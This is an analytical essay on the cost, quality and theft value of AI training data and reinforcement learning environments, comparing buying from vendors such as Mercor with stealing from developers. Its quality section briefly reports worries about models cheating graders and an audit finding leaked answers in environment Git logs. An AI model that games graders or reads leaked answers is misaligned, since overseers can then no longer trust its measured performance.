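A large company can afford each item, but the totals grow quickly. One training team told 硅星人Pro that 10,000 to 100,000 sufficiently good records can make a model quite strong in a narrow field. At 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, those records would cost between $1.5 million and $44 million. The compute to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on a dataset like DeepSeek's for R1 costs about $3,700, or perhaps ten times that with trial runs. By stealing expert data, a thief would therefore save far more than the training run would cost.

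These prices mostly reflect professional labour. Dagher reports that, for one evaluation suite, Mercor had 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience spend five to ten days each building simulated firms. That is 1,280 to 2,560 working days in total. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

The premium for exclusive work roughly indicates how much developers care about keeping it from each other. If an environment costs $300,000 when the vendor is free to sell it elsewhere, an exclusive version would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million. The buyer would be paying the extra $900,000 to $1.2 million to keep everyone else from having it, and would lose that advantage if a thief trained on a stolen copy. The premium also compensates the vendor for lost sales, however, so it doesn't directly measure what the environment adds to a model.

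### Poor quality in purchased data

Buyers complain that much of what they get is faulty. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at vendors and AI labs. The interviewees worried most about models cheating the graders and about keeping quality up as more people build tasks. Finding experts was less of a problem than managing them and checking their work. Dagher quotes Auriel Wright, who used to work on reinforcement learning at Google, telling vendors that researchers refuse bad environments because "they will make our models worse."

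硅星人Pro describes the same problem in China. Model developers there have started to calculate the return on each purchase and to run ablations, experiments that train with and without a batch of data to see whether it helped. Some found the data so disordered that they blacklisted the supplier. Many vendors also deliver static environments, in which a person has already worked through the task and set every step in advance. If a model tries another approach, the environment may have no response, so it's of little use for reinforcement learning.

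Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found almost no data industry comparable to the American one. bayesiansapien (2026) quotes him calling what existed "relatively poor quality" and adds that the labs tend to build their own data and environments. Chinese investment in vendors has grown since then, so the gap may have narrowed.

Faults can also survive in a large developer's own environments. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, which record changes to code. A model that can read these logs may find a task's answer there. CMLKevin and Sun run an AI safety community in China and hope to offer such audits, so they have some interest in finding problems. But the environments are public, so others can check the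 figure.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular public set of software repair tasks, and a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 82 (59.4 per cent). A buyer or thief who assumes that a famous name or a high price guarantees sound tasks could waste an expensive training run.

### What theft adds to a purchase

A buyer has some advantages over a thief. The vendor can match tasks to the ability of the buyer's model, supplying easier ones at first and harder ones as the model improves. Tasks stolen from a stronger developer would often be too hard for a weaker model to learn from. The buyer can also demand repairs when a grader breaks, while a thief gets no fixes or updates after the theft.

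Ready-made data may also save buyers some of the experimentation that a thief would hope to avoid. Forbes describes standard datasets that vendors can offer to many customers. According to EconoTimes, Forbes suggests that these may reduce the time Chinese labs spend testing training approaches.

But a vendor can't legitimately sell everything a thief might take:

- Exclusive datasets and environments, which a developer paid extra to keep from its competitors.
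- Rubrics and annotator instructions that a developer's own staff wrote, often after seeing how earlier versions failed.
- Records of which purchased material worked, including rejected batches, repaired tests and the proportions of the final mix.
- Files made with the developer's own models, such as raw reasoning traces, reward models and the success rate on each task.

The third item could be especially valuable given the complaints about quality. Developers do the final check on vendor data themselves, so their storage should hold a cleaner version than the vendor's. It may also hold the results of tests that no vendor saw. Someone who bought ten datasets and then stole a list of the two that had helped a frontier model could skip most of the ablations, and the list would be small enough to email. The buyer's own base model might respond differently to the data, but the list would still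 be a much better starting point than the vendors' sales material.

A theft from a vendor gives an attacker less of this. A breach like Mercor's would expose tasks, expert answers and perhaps some customers' instructions, but probably not the developers' reward models or training results, which a vendor has little need to hold. The developers' comments on past deliveries might reveal some of this missing information.

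Stealing any one dataset may not save an attacker much time. Mercor's 256 professionals needed only a week or two because they could work in parallel, and a customer with enough money could order something similar. The attacker would save more time on deciding what to order, which depends on months of experiments and on feedback from models the attacker doesn't have.

Tencent or Alibaba can buy a simulated workplace for $300,000 and get support with it, so stealing an ordinary one would save them little relative to their budgets. A stolen copy could be worth more to a small company that couldn't afford the market price, but that company would also struggle to pay for the reinforcement learning. The large Chinese developers have the most to gain from stealing the exclusive work and internal records, because they already have the compute and staff to use them.
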